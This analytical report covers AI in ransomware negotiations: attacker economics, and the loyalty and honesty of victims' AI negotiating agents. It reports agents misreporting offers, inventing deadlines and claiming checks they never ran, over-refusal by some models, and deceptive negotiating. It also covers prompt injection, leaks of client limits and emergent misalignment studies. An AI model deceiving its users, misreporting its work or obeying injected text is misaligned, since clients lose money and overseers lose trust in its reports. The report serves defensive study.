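Better information also doesn't increase what a victim can pay. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts agreed that ransoms for companies with $10–50 million in yearly revenue depend mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. They expected only modest gains from AI. But they were largely considering AI's skill at cryptography, so their estimates are weak evidence about a model that is good at haggling.

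AI may be making attackers' promises less believable. According to a source in Insurance Business' *Ransomware used to have rules. AI just blew them up*, easy-to-use tools have attracted hobbyists who think they have encrypted a victim's files but "don't really know how encryption keys work". If the invented company thought the attackers' decryptor had a 50% chance of working instead of 90%, its limit before the talks would fall from $980,000 to $500,000. Attackers could restore some of the victim's confidence by unlocking a few test files, and an established group would lose less of that confidence than an unknown one.

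Victims once paid partly because they couldn't tell what attackers had taken. Coveware notes that in Cl0p's 2023 campaign against users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, many victims worked this out for themselves, and few paid. AI should make that work faster, but knowing what was stolen may matter less than it used to. In Cl0p's 2025 campaign against Oracle users, most victims couldn't tell what had been stolen and the data was often sensitive, yet their response was one of the weakest Cl0p has had.

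Faster recovery would do more for victims whose systems are locked. If AI cut the invented company's rebuilding time from 20 days to 17, its limit would fall by $270,000. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) shows no sign of such an improvement. It reports that the average recovery cost rose 11% to $1.7 million and the share of attacks that encrypted data rose from 50% to 56%.

Attackers could also gain a lot if AI helped them destroy backups. GuidePoint Security finds that victims now pay mainly when attackers have done this. The invented company would pay at most $80,000 with good backups and $980,000 without them, so an AI agent that reliably found and wiped backups would strengthen an attacker far more than a persuasive chatbot would.

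### When haggling becomes cheap

Attackers who hit small victims have mostly set a fixed price because bargaining takes time. AI could change that, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 20% of small firms would pay $10,000 after some haggling, while 30% would pay a fixed demand of $1,000.

| | Fixed demand | Person haggles | AI haggles | Much weaker AI haggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
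| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Average income per victim | $300 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Cost per victim | About $0 | $5,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Profit per victim | $300 | –$3,000 | $1,950 | $450 |

Haggling loses money if a person does it at $5,000 a case, and a fixed demand is better. With an AI at $50 a case, haggling is much more profitable than a fixed demand, and it would still be more profitable if just over 3.5% of victims paid, so the AI doesn't have to bargain well. At a payment rate of 20%, haggling would be worthwhile for a person only on ransoms above $26,500, but for an AI on any ransom above $1,750.

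Model fees are probably not the obstacle. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that carried out an entire attack for about $0.70 in model fees and could make attacks on small victims profitable. That figure doesn't include a week of negotiation, but ransom chats are short. Most of the $50 would pay for a person to check payments, send decryptors and deal with confused victims.

Small victims would gain from cheap bargaining too. Nobody would pay a negotiator $15,000 to reduce a $10,000 ransom, but an AI adviser that cost $50 and cut the ransom by a quarter would save $2,450. If both sides used AI, small victims who now pay a fixed $1,000 might still be worse off, because attackers would aim for much more.

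So far the payment data don't show this. An increase in small negotiated ransoms should lower the typical payment, but the median payment reported by Chainalysis more than quadrupled in 2025. GuidePoint expects more attacks on organisations once too small or obscure to interest a human attacker, according to Hinton, and it advises companies to stop assuming that attackers' limited time protects them.

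### More victims or more pressure

Uren contrasts two ways extortion groups respond when victims refuse to pay. INC and Lynx use AI to break into more organisations, while FulcrumSec uses it to increase its leverage over each victim. If the share of victims who pay falls from 30% to 20%, a group needs either 50% more victims or 50% larger payments to keep its income.

AI has made it easier to attack many organisations. One attacker used hundreds of AI agents to attack PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign hit 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to research by the security firm GreyNoise that Hinton reports.

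Cl0p tested the volume strategy before such agents existed. Coveware estimates how many victims of its campaigns paid, and multiplying those rates by the number of organisations affected gives a rough count of payers:

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% | About 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
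| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The estimates are based on Coveware's own clients, so the last column could be far off. Still, it suggests that attackers can make up for a lower payment rate by hitting more victims. The payment rate fell by seven eighths between the GoAnywhere and MOVEit campaigns, yet the number of payers probably more than doubled. In the Cleo campaign, it seems that no victims paid, so adding more victims at that rate would not have helped.

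Qilin recently listed twice as many victims but had a third fewer traced payments, which is also discouraging for attackers who rely on volume. Akira did better in 2025, when its high-volume campaign against mid-sized companies had a higher payment rate than average, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). Akira was encrypting files, and victims with locked systems have more reason to pay than victims of Cl0p's thefts.

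FulcrumSec claims 25 break-ins and, according to Uren, has sometimes collected a ransom, but its total income is unknown. The evidence of high earnings is better for groups whose methods don't depend on AI analysis. Uren's *Data Theft Extortion Is Booming! Hooray!* cites a report that two law firms paid the Silent Ransom Group $10 million and $18 million. The group often goes from first contact to demand within a day and takes whatever it can get quickly. Another group, BlackFile, used phone calls to steal passwords and collected more than $10 million between February and mid-May 2026, or about 13 payments at its average ransom of $750,000.

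These groups got their leverage by choosing victims with sensitive data. Hinton reports that GuidePoint makes a similar point about ShinyHunters and Cl0p. Traced payments to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 in 2026, while Cl0p's latest campaign, which mostly took engineering files, has produced no confirmed payments. GuidePoint attributes the difference to regulation, since a leak of customers' personal data creates more legal pressure than a leak of product specifications. A law firm already knows that leaking its clients' secrets would be harmful, so AI analysis probably adds most when the sensitive material is hard to find or interpret, as in the lender's tangled database.

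A group can use both strategies. SC Magazine UK reports that DragonForce, which has many affiliates, has advertised a service that uses AI to process stolen data and produce material to pressure victims. If the service works, affiliates could get the kind of analysis FulcrumSec does without learning to do it themselves.

INC and FulcrumSec entered Coveware's rankings in the third quarter of 2026, with 5% and 4% of its cases. These shares are close, and they measure attacks rather than income, so they can't show which strategy earns more.

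### GuidePoint's claim of a structural advantage

GuidePoint Security says that AI gives attackers a "structural advantage" in negotiations. Language models remove language barriers, make weak groups seem professional and help attackers apply more psychological pressure. GuidePoint thinks victims who haven't prepared will suffer most.

GuidePoint's own figures only partly fit this claim. Fewer of its clients now pay, but those who do pay more on average. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation* (2026) that attackers are pursuing larger payments from fewer victims, which would be consistent with attackers having more power in each negotiation.

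But average payments can rise even when attackers gain no power. Suppose four victims have limits of $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, and each pays its limit. The average payment is $250,000. If the first two buy good backups and stop paying, the average rises 40% to $350,000, although the attackers get no more from anyone. This could explain the rise among GuidePoint's clients, if it wasn't just chance.

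GuidePoint's claim is strongest for negotiations like the lender's, in which FulcrumSec could justify its price in detail. Even there, the group's clear English may not have come from AI. The same report notes that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers.

Victims tend to agree with GuidePoint. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which two thirds of victims said AI had made the attacks on them more effective. However, victims usually can't see how an attacker worked, and a more effective attack doesn't necessarily mean the attacker negotiated more effectively.

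Briefly's *More companies paying ransoms as AI-powered cyberattacks intensify* provides rare support for GuidePoint's view. It reports a payment rate of 24.3% for 2025, up from 14.4% in 2024, and credits AI with helping attackers find the most damaging data. The 2025 rate is close to other estimates, but the 2024 rate is an outlier. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) describes Chainalysis's 2025 rate of about 28% as a record low, so Chainalysis's 2024 rate must have been about twice Briefly's or higher. Briefly's unusually low 2024 figure explains the rise at least as well as AI does.

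### Business models or technology

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, that money drives changes in cybercrime far more than technology does. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, its techniques were nearly a decade old, but criminals had begun to target organisations instead of individuals, divide the work among specialists, take payment in cryptocurrency and build brands that victims recognised. On this view, criminals keep using methods that work for as long as they make money.

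Lyne and MacColl also doubt that finding more ways into networks will matter much, because attackers already have plenty of potential victims. Cl0p showed signs of struggling to manage the number it got from MOVEit. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to first help criminals exploit and make money from the large stock of stolen data they already hold.

Much of the payment record supports them. The number of listed victims is at a record high while total payments have stayed roughly flat, and criminals obtained some of the largest recent ransoms by making phone calls and walking into offices. The move to data theft also looks like a response to victims' better backups.

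Akira's case counts against their argument about access. The group's traced income fell by nearly 80% after it lost its mass supply of SonicWall passwords, and GuidePoint Security concludes that access determines payment volume in the short term. Both views may be right at different scales. Criminals as a whole have plenty of ways in, but a particular group can run short of networks it can encrypt completely.

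Lyne and MacColl say criminals are unlikely to adopt autonomous agents widely unless existing methods become much less profitable, which they think has not happened. But Chainalysis's totals imply that attackers earned about a third less per claimed victim in 2025 than in 2024. If Lyne and MacColl are right, criminals may already have a motive to adopt agents, and AI could spread soon.

Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, expects much faster change. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports McArdle's forecasts for 2027, made at a conference in Dublin in November:

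- AI tools will find and exploit weaknesses so easily that access to networks will lose value, and brokers will sell higher levels of access instead.
- Criminals will sort stolen data into valuable collections and sell them, alongside extortion.
- The number of groups will grow, and large groups will take over small ones for their technology or affiliates.
- Attackers will threaten to tamper with the AI systems that companies use to manage their data.

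Some of these trends began before McArdle spoke, so their continuation wouldn't confirm his forecast. The average price of access had fallen by more than two thirds by early 2026. GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter, up from 76 a year earlier, and Davison reports that the ten largest groups' share of activity had fallen below half. A wave of takeovers would be a better test of the forecast because it would reverse that last trend.

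Most of McArdle's forecasts concern hacking and selling, which affect bargaining only indirectly. A reliable market for stolen data would make deals rarer, because attackers would want more for their silence and victims would trust their promises less. In The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, however, MacColl said he didn't see large opportunities for criminals in personal data and that they wanted corporate data they could use for extortion or further break-ins.

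McArdle and the RUSI commentary agree that AI will matter in how attackers use data after stealing it. They disagree mainly about how soon, and McArdle has set a date by which the prediction can be checked.

### How to detect an effect of AI

Payment rates could have fallen even if AI has helped attackers, because other changes may have helped victims more. They could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) says that stricter privacy rules have increased the leverage of attackers who steal data. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

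| Cause | What it should change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI in negotiations | Similar victims pay more to groups that use it, starting when those groups adopt it | No published comparison |
| Better backups | Payments for decryptors fall, but payments for silence don't | Victims pay mainly when attackers destroy backups, but payments for silence have fallen too |
| Police action | Payments to the targeted group fall sharply after an operation | GuidePoint finds that groups more often collapse through disputes and lost affiliates |
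| Distrust | Payments for silence fall, even when the data is sensitive | Cl0p's Oracle campaign fits, but the law firms' payments don't |
| Stricter privacy law | Payments for silence rise in the countries that changed their rules | Attackers have more leverage, according to DLA Piper |

The most useful test of AI's effect on bargaining power would compare negotiations by the same group before and after it adopted a particular tool. DragonForce's analysis service might allow this comparison if negotiators could tell which affiliates used it. But affiliates would probably order an analysis when they had unusually valuable files, so researchers would have to compare victims with similar data.

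They would also need to measure the ransom as a share of the loss the victim expected payment to prevent. This is a better measure than the discount, because an attacker can produce any discount by raising its opening demand. The victim would have to write down the expected loss before the talks began, since a frightening analysis from the attacker could change the estimate. Insurers and incident-response firms are the most likely to have such records.

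Whether distrust is what stops victims from paying can be tested more clearly. If it is, payments for silence should fall in the months after the Silent Ransom Group's leak, while payments for decryptors should hold steady.

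## Can a victim's AI agent be kept loyal to the victim?

The surest way to keep a negotiating agent loyal is to limit what it knows and what it can do. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. In experiments, AI agents negotiating for someone often settle too easily, reveal their client's limit or follow instructions from the other side. Most of these experiments concerned refunds, bills and second-hand goods, and none involved a real extortionist.

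### Telling the agent what to aim for

Suppose ransomware has shut down a hospital's systems and ambulances are taking patients elsewhere. The attackers will accept less money if the talks drag on, but the hospital's executives value the lost care at $200,000 a day.

| Choice | Ransom | Days without systems | Lost care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first demand | $2,000,000 | 2 | $400,000 | $2,400,000 |
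| Settle after three days | $1,100,000 | 5 | $1,000,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Settle after ten days | $600,000 | 12 | $2,400,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Refuse and rebuild | $0 | 20 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

An agent told to settle as fast as possible would accept the first demand. An agent told to pay the lowest ransom would hold out for $600,000, or refuse to pay at all if its instructions allowed that. Only an agent told to minimise total harm would settle after three days.

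The agent can't work out for itself what a day of lost care is worth. If the executives put it above $300,000, the hospital should accept the first demand, and if they put it below about $73,000, it should refuse. The ten-day deal is not the best choice at any value. New facts can also change the right choice. If engineers found that they could rebuild in six days, refusing would cost $1,200,000 and be better than any deal.

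Even with the right goal, an agent may be too eager to agree. Developers train AI assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that in a negotiation these habits lead agents to disclose too much, give way too easily and prefer a bad deal to none.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested whether AI agents act in their user's interest by having four models each buy a product for a user. The seller always opened above the user's maximum price, as many extortion groups do. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, usually close to that maximum. In 95% of cases, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor argued for its user. The other three models bargained diligently but still got poor outcomes about 90% of the time. Telling the agents to fight for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its score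 by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues also saw some agents fail in the opposite way, getting stuck in long exchanges that never reached a deal. Such a delay would cost the hospital $200,000 a day.

One remedy is to have a simple program choose the offers instead of the language model. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 downloadable models negotiated for a simulated client. An agent succeeded only if it got an acceptable deal, or walked away when there was none, without breaking its client's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A program with fixed rules and no language model succeeded in 92%, but it had an advantage because its rules used knowledge of how the scenarios were built. A hospital could have a program calculate each offer from figures that its staff update, and use the language model only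 to word the message.

The number of deals and the profit made are both poor measures of such a system. In Liu's test, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of duty. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small model to maximise its own gains, and it became a stronger but less honest bargainer.

### What the agent gives away

An agent that knows the insurance limit and the most its client would pay can reveal both in one sentence. In Liu's test, models stated the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they broke it. One agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly $145.

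Liu programmed the other side to offer the client's limit once it knew the figure, so these tests show the worst case. When the rule-based program added one sentence revealing the limit, its share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. AI opponents often take less advantage of this information. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, agents that knew the other side's limit got worse prices than agents that had to guess, because their opening offers were less aggressive. But a victim can't count on criminals to bargain this way. BlackCat's attackers paid Angelo Martino, the corrupt negotiator, for this kind of information.

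More capable models leak less of a client's private information, but they still leak some. In *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an opponent tried to work out a client's secrets from a single reply. The opponent recovered about 11% of the sensitive information, weighted by importance, from Claude Opus 4.8's replies and 19% from GPT-5.5's. Both companies have since released newer models. The opponent in the test started with no private information, whereas extortionists may have read the victim's accounts. An attacker who already has a rough idea of the most the victim will pay needs only a small hint to confirm it.

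Telling an agent to keep a secret gives only limited protection. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that several small OpenAI models often disclosed their negotiating limits early despite instructions not to. In *MAGPIE* (2025), researchers told some agents exactly which facts were private and left others to judge. The explicit instructions reduced leaks by only about four percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and five for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

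Training works better. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained small models against an opponent that tried to extract secrets, and rewarded them for completing the task without leaking. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the leakage score fell from 37% to under 6%, and performance on the task improved slightly.

Researchers disagree about whether agents can become more discreet without becoming less useful. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that required an agent to both protect and help its client. Three of the models failed more than half the time, almost always by refusing reasonable requests. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputing bills. Li and Shi tried better instructions and extra training, and concluded that reducing leaks always increased refusals and that reducing refusals always increased leaks. But Huang, Chen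 and colleagues later ran the same test on one of the models they had trained. Its rate of wrongly refusing or ignoring requests fell from 42% to 11%, while its leak rate fell slightly, from 12% to 10%. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model.

An agent can also reveal its limit through the pattern of its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which a buyer's offers rose towards a secret limit between $2,000 and $8,000. Programs trained on past negotiations estimated the limit to within about $300 more than 80% of the time. The task was fairly easy because the buyer used a fixed formula that always ended at the limit. Adding random amounts to the offers cut the success rate to between 33% and 40%, but made the negotiations 43% longer. For the hospital, stretching five days of talks to seven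 would cost $400,000, which may be more than it is worth to keep the limit secret.

If the client approves offers one at a time, the agent doesn't need to know the client's limit, but other facts are sensitive too, such as the state of the backups or the date of a board meeting. A sensible rule is to give the agent only facts that the client could tolerate the attackers seeing. A separate program can block messages that contain particular figures, but it would probably miss a remark such as "we're keen to get this finished".

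### When every message comes from an adversary

Most AI agents receive malicious messages only occasionally, but an agent in a ransom negotiation spends hours or days processing text written by criminals, who may also send it files.

The most direct danger is prompt injection, in which attackers write text that the agent wrongly treats as instructions, for example to disclose something or accept an offer. The models in Liu's study obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. Injected instructions raised the share of negotiations in which the agent breached its duty by 16 percentage points, compared with the same scenarios with a cooperative opponent. Questions designed to extract secrets raised it by four points, while false urgency and invented rules had no clear effect.

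Liu's test left out the strongest commercial models, which resist injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios with a web browser. With only 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be up to about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

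A ransom chat may be harder than these tests. An agent reading a web page can usually ignore every instruction on it, but an agent talking to extortionists has to act on some of their requests, such as choosing two files for a test decryption or using a particular payment address.

Attackers also use ordinary pressure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*, 2026) tested LLM buyers against sellers who begged, insulted them or refused to move. On the paper's measure of bargaining success, GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 against the begging seller, 0.14 against the insulting one and 0.02 against the stubborn one. A much smaller model, trained to get good prices, scored 0.70, 0.50 and 0.13. Training helped, but even the trained model got little from the seller who wouldn't move, and extortion groups often claim that they won't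 move.

Some methods that would fail against people work on AI agents. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a model invent about 30,000 strange negotiating stories based on Wikipedia articles. Two copies of GPT-5.1 always reached deals that suited both sides when they bargained normally, but when the buyer used the strange stories, the seller sometimes accepted a loss. The researchers suspect that developers mainly train models to resist tricks that work on humans. They also mention journalists who persuaded an AI running a vending machine to give away snacks, using excuses that a human seller would have dismissed.

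Victims can limit the damage a manipulated model could do by splitting the work. One model would read the attackers' messages and fill in a short form listing the demand, the deadline and the payment address. It would have no access to money, client files or the email system, so it could still misreport the demand but couldn't send a payment. A separate program would calculate the offer, and a person would read anything that didn't fit the form. Files from the attackers should go to an isolated machine.

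### How much authority to give it

An agent's mandate can set two thresholds, one for what it may accept alone and one for what it must always refuse. The agent must ask the client about anything in between. Liu's agents had such mandates, but they closed a deal or shared a protected document without the required permission in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the client tightened its limit during the talks, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. This matters in a ransomware case because the most the victim will pay can fall each time engineers recover another server.

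When Liu gave one model a program that blocks unapproved agreements, the program prevented nearly all unauthorised deals. But the model's overall success rate did not clearly improve, because the program didn't check messages for secrets.

A ransom victim has little reason to let an agent accept any price without human approval. The agent also doesn't need a cryptocurrency wallet, because a payment firm can hold the money and release it only when a named executive signs. Any spending limit should apply to the total paid over the whole case, since attackers may split a demand into several payments or demand more later.

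Sanctions checks need the same separation. An agent might skip a check, use an old list or report a check it never made. In the simulated negotiations in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), some agents told their users they had done things they hadn't. The payment firm should therefore run its own check and send the result to the person who approves the payment, without passing it through the agent.

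### What human approval is worth

Pan and colleagues compared agents working alone with agents that could consult a user simulated by another AI model. Across seven bargaining games and eight models, agents with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave advice only at the start, and there was no gain when the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

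Involving a user also had a drawback. In 14.3% of the games, agents misled or pressured their own user, for instance by reporting the wrong offer or inventing a deadline. The users couldn't see the negotiation, so they had to trust the agent's account. A ransom victim can avoid this problem by letting the approver read the original chat instead of a summary. RansomwareHelp's clients lacked this protection when the company allegedly negotiated without their knowledge.

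One person can easily read a single ransom chat. Of the published chats that Meurs and colleagues studied, 91% had 100 messages or fewer, usually spread over days. Reviewing every message gets harder when a firm uses agents to handle more cases with fewer staff. A reviewer with 20 cases and 30 messages a day in each would have to read 600 messages a day, which would take ten hours at one a minute. Under that load, the reviewer is likely to approve messages by habit, like the passive users in the experiment.

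The firm could require the reviewer's approval only for messages that contain a price, a promise or a fact about the client, and let the agent send routine replies. But an agent might leak a secret in a message that looks routine, so a program, not the agent, should decide which messages need approval. The victim doesn't have to match the speed of an attacker's chatbot. Waiting an hour for a review costs little in data-only extortion, and about $8,000 in the hospital's case.

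### Who answers for its promises

The law's rules for human agents don't fit software neatly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent agrees to act for a principal and under its control, which software can't do. Anthropic let its Claude models close 186 real sales without human approval, then said that legal frameworks for such transactions "simply don't exist yet" and that it didn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

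The older rules still suggest where disputes would arise. An agent acting with actual authority binds its principal, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The principal can also be bound if its own words or conduct led someone to reasonably believe the agent had authority. Principals who want to avoid responsibility usually argue that the agent never represented them or that it exceeded its authority.

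Extortionists could hardly sue a victim for breaking a promise to pay them, so a legal dispute is more likely to be with a payment firm. Suppose the hospital lets its agent email the firm, and the firm has acted on those emails before. If the agent then orders a transfer that nobody approved, the firm could argue that the hospital had made the agent appear authorized. The hospital can weaken that argument by telling the firm in writing, before any attack, that only two named executives can order payments.

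The hospital might also blame the incident-response firm that ran the agent, and that firm might blame the model's developer. Their contracts will probably decide how much each can recover, so the hospital should settle in advance who is responsible for an unauthorised offer or a leaked payment limit. None of this would protect the hospital from sanctions liability.

### Compared with a human negotiator

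Human negotiators have many of the same faults. A negotiator paid a percentage of the ransom has the wrong objective, much like an agent told to settle quickly. Human negotiators and AI agents can both reveal the victim's limit by accident or give in to pressure.

An AI agent can't take a bribe for itself or run up gambling debts. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an old remark that people trust computers more than humans because computers "do not embezzle", but adds that AI agents still don't reliably serve their users. Some use confidential information for other purposes, such as training new models. The people who run an agent can also be corrupt. Martino sold the secrets of five clients, but an employee who could read every client's instructions to an agent might be able to sell the secrets of hundreds.

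A firm can test and monitor an AI agent more thoroughly than a human negotiator. It can run the agent through thousands of simulated negotiations before using it, and record every message it sends. It can also withhold the victim's payment limit from the agent, whereas a person might take offence or lose interest in the case.

The most serious new danger is that agents built on the same model can share flaws. A phrase that makes one agent reveal its client's secrets will probably work on the others. Attackers could buy access to the model and practise in private for weeks. A human negotiator's mistake usually harms one client, but a group that found such a phrase could use it on every victim with that agent until somebody noticed.

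Firms that rely on a few model developers also depend on how each new version behaves. Li and Shi found that Qwen3-32B usually protected its client while following reasonable requests, but the later Qwen3.5-27B refused too much. GPT-5 failed in 93% of their tests on new tasks, mostly because it also refused too much. A routine update could therefore leave a hospital with an agent that won't draft a reply during an attack. Firms can reduce this risk by keeping the model version fixed during a case, retesting before each update and having a human negotiator ready to take over.

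## Should a victim's AI agent deceive an extortionist?

An AI agent can be loyal to its client without lying for them. Human negotiators routinely bluff about money, authority and delays, so a firm that gives the job to an AI has to decide how much bluffing to allow. The best default is probably an agent that keeps secrets but never makes false statements, because lying is less useful than it seems.

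### Withholding, misleading and lying

The 2025 Akira chat contains two of these clearly and possibly the third:

- Withholding is keeping a fact back. The victim opened at $35,000 without saying how much higher it would go.
- Misleading is causing a false belief without saying anything false. The victim raised its offer from $155,000 to only $160,000, as if it had nearly reached its limit, and later paid $200,000.
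- Lying is stating something the speaker thinks is false, so that the other side will believe it. The victim said that it had no insurance, which was a lie if it had a policy. The transcript doesn't settle that.

A victim can protect most of what it needs to hide by withholding information, without lying. Suppose the invented company would pay up to $980,000 and the attackers would accept $300,000. An even split of that range would give a price of $640,000, but if the company revealed its limit, the attackers could demand nearly $980,000. The company can avoid that extra cost of about $340,000 by declining to answer. It needs to lie only if declining would reveal its limit, or if it wants the attackers to think the limit is lower than they already believe.

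### The case for lying to a criminal

Philosophers have long argued about a harder case, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks whether the friend he is hunting is inside. The French writer Benjamin Constant held that nobody owes the truth to a person with no right to it. Immanuel Kant replied in 1797 that a householder who can't avoid answering must answer truthfully. If the householder lies, and the friend has meanwhile slipped out and is killed when he meets the murderer in the street, Kant would hold the householder responsible for the death.

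Few readers have accepted this, and Kant himself seems to have been more lenient elsewhere. In a student's notes on his ethics lectures, Kant considers a robber who seizes someone by the throat and demands to know where the money is. Kant allows the victim to say something false, because the robber means to misuse the truth and knows he has no right to it. An extortion group is much closer to the robber than to the murderer. Kant's strict rule also applies only when a person can't avoid answering, and a victim in a typed chat can nearly always decline.

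The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that one of Kant's own tests permits lying to the murderer at the door. The test asks whether an action would still work if everyone did it. A murderer who hides his purpose assumes that the householder doesn't know it, so he would believe the answer even if everybody lied to murderers. Her argument doesn't transfer well to ransom talks, because extortionists announce their purpose and would stop believing victims if every victim lied to them.

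Work on business bluffing supports a narrower permission to deceive. Albert Carr, in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), compared business to poker, where nobody expects players to tell the truth about their cards. The comparison fits ransom talks imperfectly because poker players choose to play, but a victim forced to negotiate surely has at least as much right to bluff as a willing player.

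Under the philosopher Thomas Carson's more useful test, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker in effect guarantees that it is true. Negotiators who say "this is our final offer" usually make no such guarantee. Carson also thought it generally acceptable to misstate one's position to someone who is probably doing the same. Akira meets that condition, since it told a victim in 2026 that there was no discount and offered one in the same message. But both sides rely on some statements in a ransom chat, such as how many servers the price covers or whether a test payment arrived. A bluff about those would be an ordinary lie and could ruin the deal.

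These arguments make a good case that a human victim may lie to an extortionist, but they don't show that a company should build software to do it.

### How often AI negotiators already lie

Language models often deceive in negotiations without being told to. *Used Car Salesbots?* by Miceli-Barone and colleagues includes a seller that could have gone as low as $1.29. It asked for $1.95 and said this was a fair price, only 1% above cost.

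*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) gave AI sellers damaging private information about what they were selling, and every model tested concealed it or otherwise deceived the buyer. An automated detector flagged 179 deceptions in 100 negotiations by the smallest seller, a version of Qwen, and 83 when a much larger Qwen model played both sides. These counts include concealment, so they overstate how often the models lied outright. A ransom victim has no duty to tell attackers about its backups, even though a car seller may have a duty to tell a buyer the truth about the brakes.

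Allowing AI agents to deceive seems to make them more deceptive but not more successful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts deceived more than 84% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, the deception density score of GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates stayed at about 12% or below. In longer exchanges, some of the best models won 80% of the time without explicit permission to deceive and 66% with it.

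Lying may still bring a small gain. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 multi-issue negotiations that ended in deals benefiting both sides. Agents that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the gains. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference, about 0.6 lies per message, was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the gains. For the invented company on the first day of talks, when the two sides' limits were $590,000 apart, that is about $11,000, or roughly the cost of three hours of outage.

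Even that figure probably overstates the benefit of lying, because the analysis leaves out negotiations that collapsed, including any in which a lie offended the other side so much that it walked away. The link may also not be causal, since the models that lie most may bargain harder in other ways.

The chance of detection also matters. Sellers in *Thinking Out Loud* got higher prices when no deception detector was monitoring them. Extortionists who have stolen a victim's files can use them to check some of the victim's claims.

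### Whether a habit of bluffing would spread

The most troubling objection is that a model trained to deceive criminals might start deceiving other people. The evidence includes *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. The answers in these examples contained undisclosed security holes that the user had not asked for. The trained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

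*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that later researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears in models of many kinds and sizes, even when the training changes very little of the model. The cause is still disputed. The measured rates shift substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, so "20%" is better read as "often" than as an exact rate.

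The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers. A firm might therefore be able to check in advance where a particular model is vulnerable.

Sanctioned bluffing differs from these cases because a bluffing agent would do what its client had asked, whereas the insecure code harmed a user who didn't know about it. Betley and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared.

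*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turned this into a remedy. The researchers added to the training examples an instruction that openly asked for bad behaviour, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removed it after training. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples but misbehaved much less elsewhere. By analogy, training an agent on examples where the client has explicitly authorised a bluff against an extortionist should make it less dishonest elsewhere than training it on examples in which it just lies.

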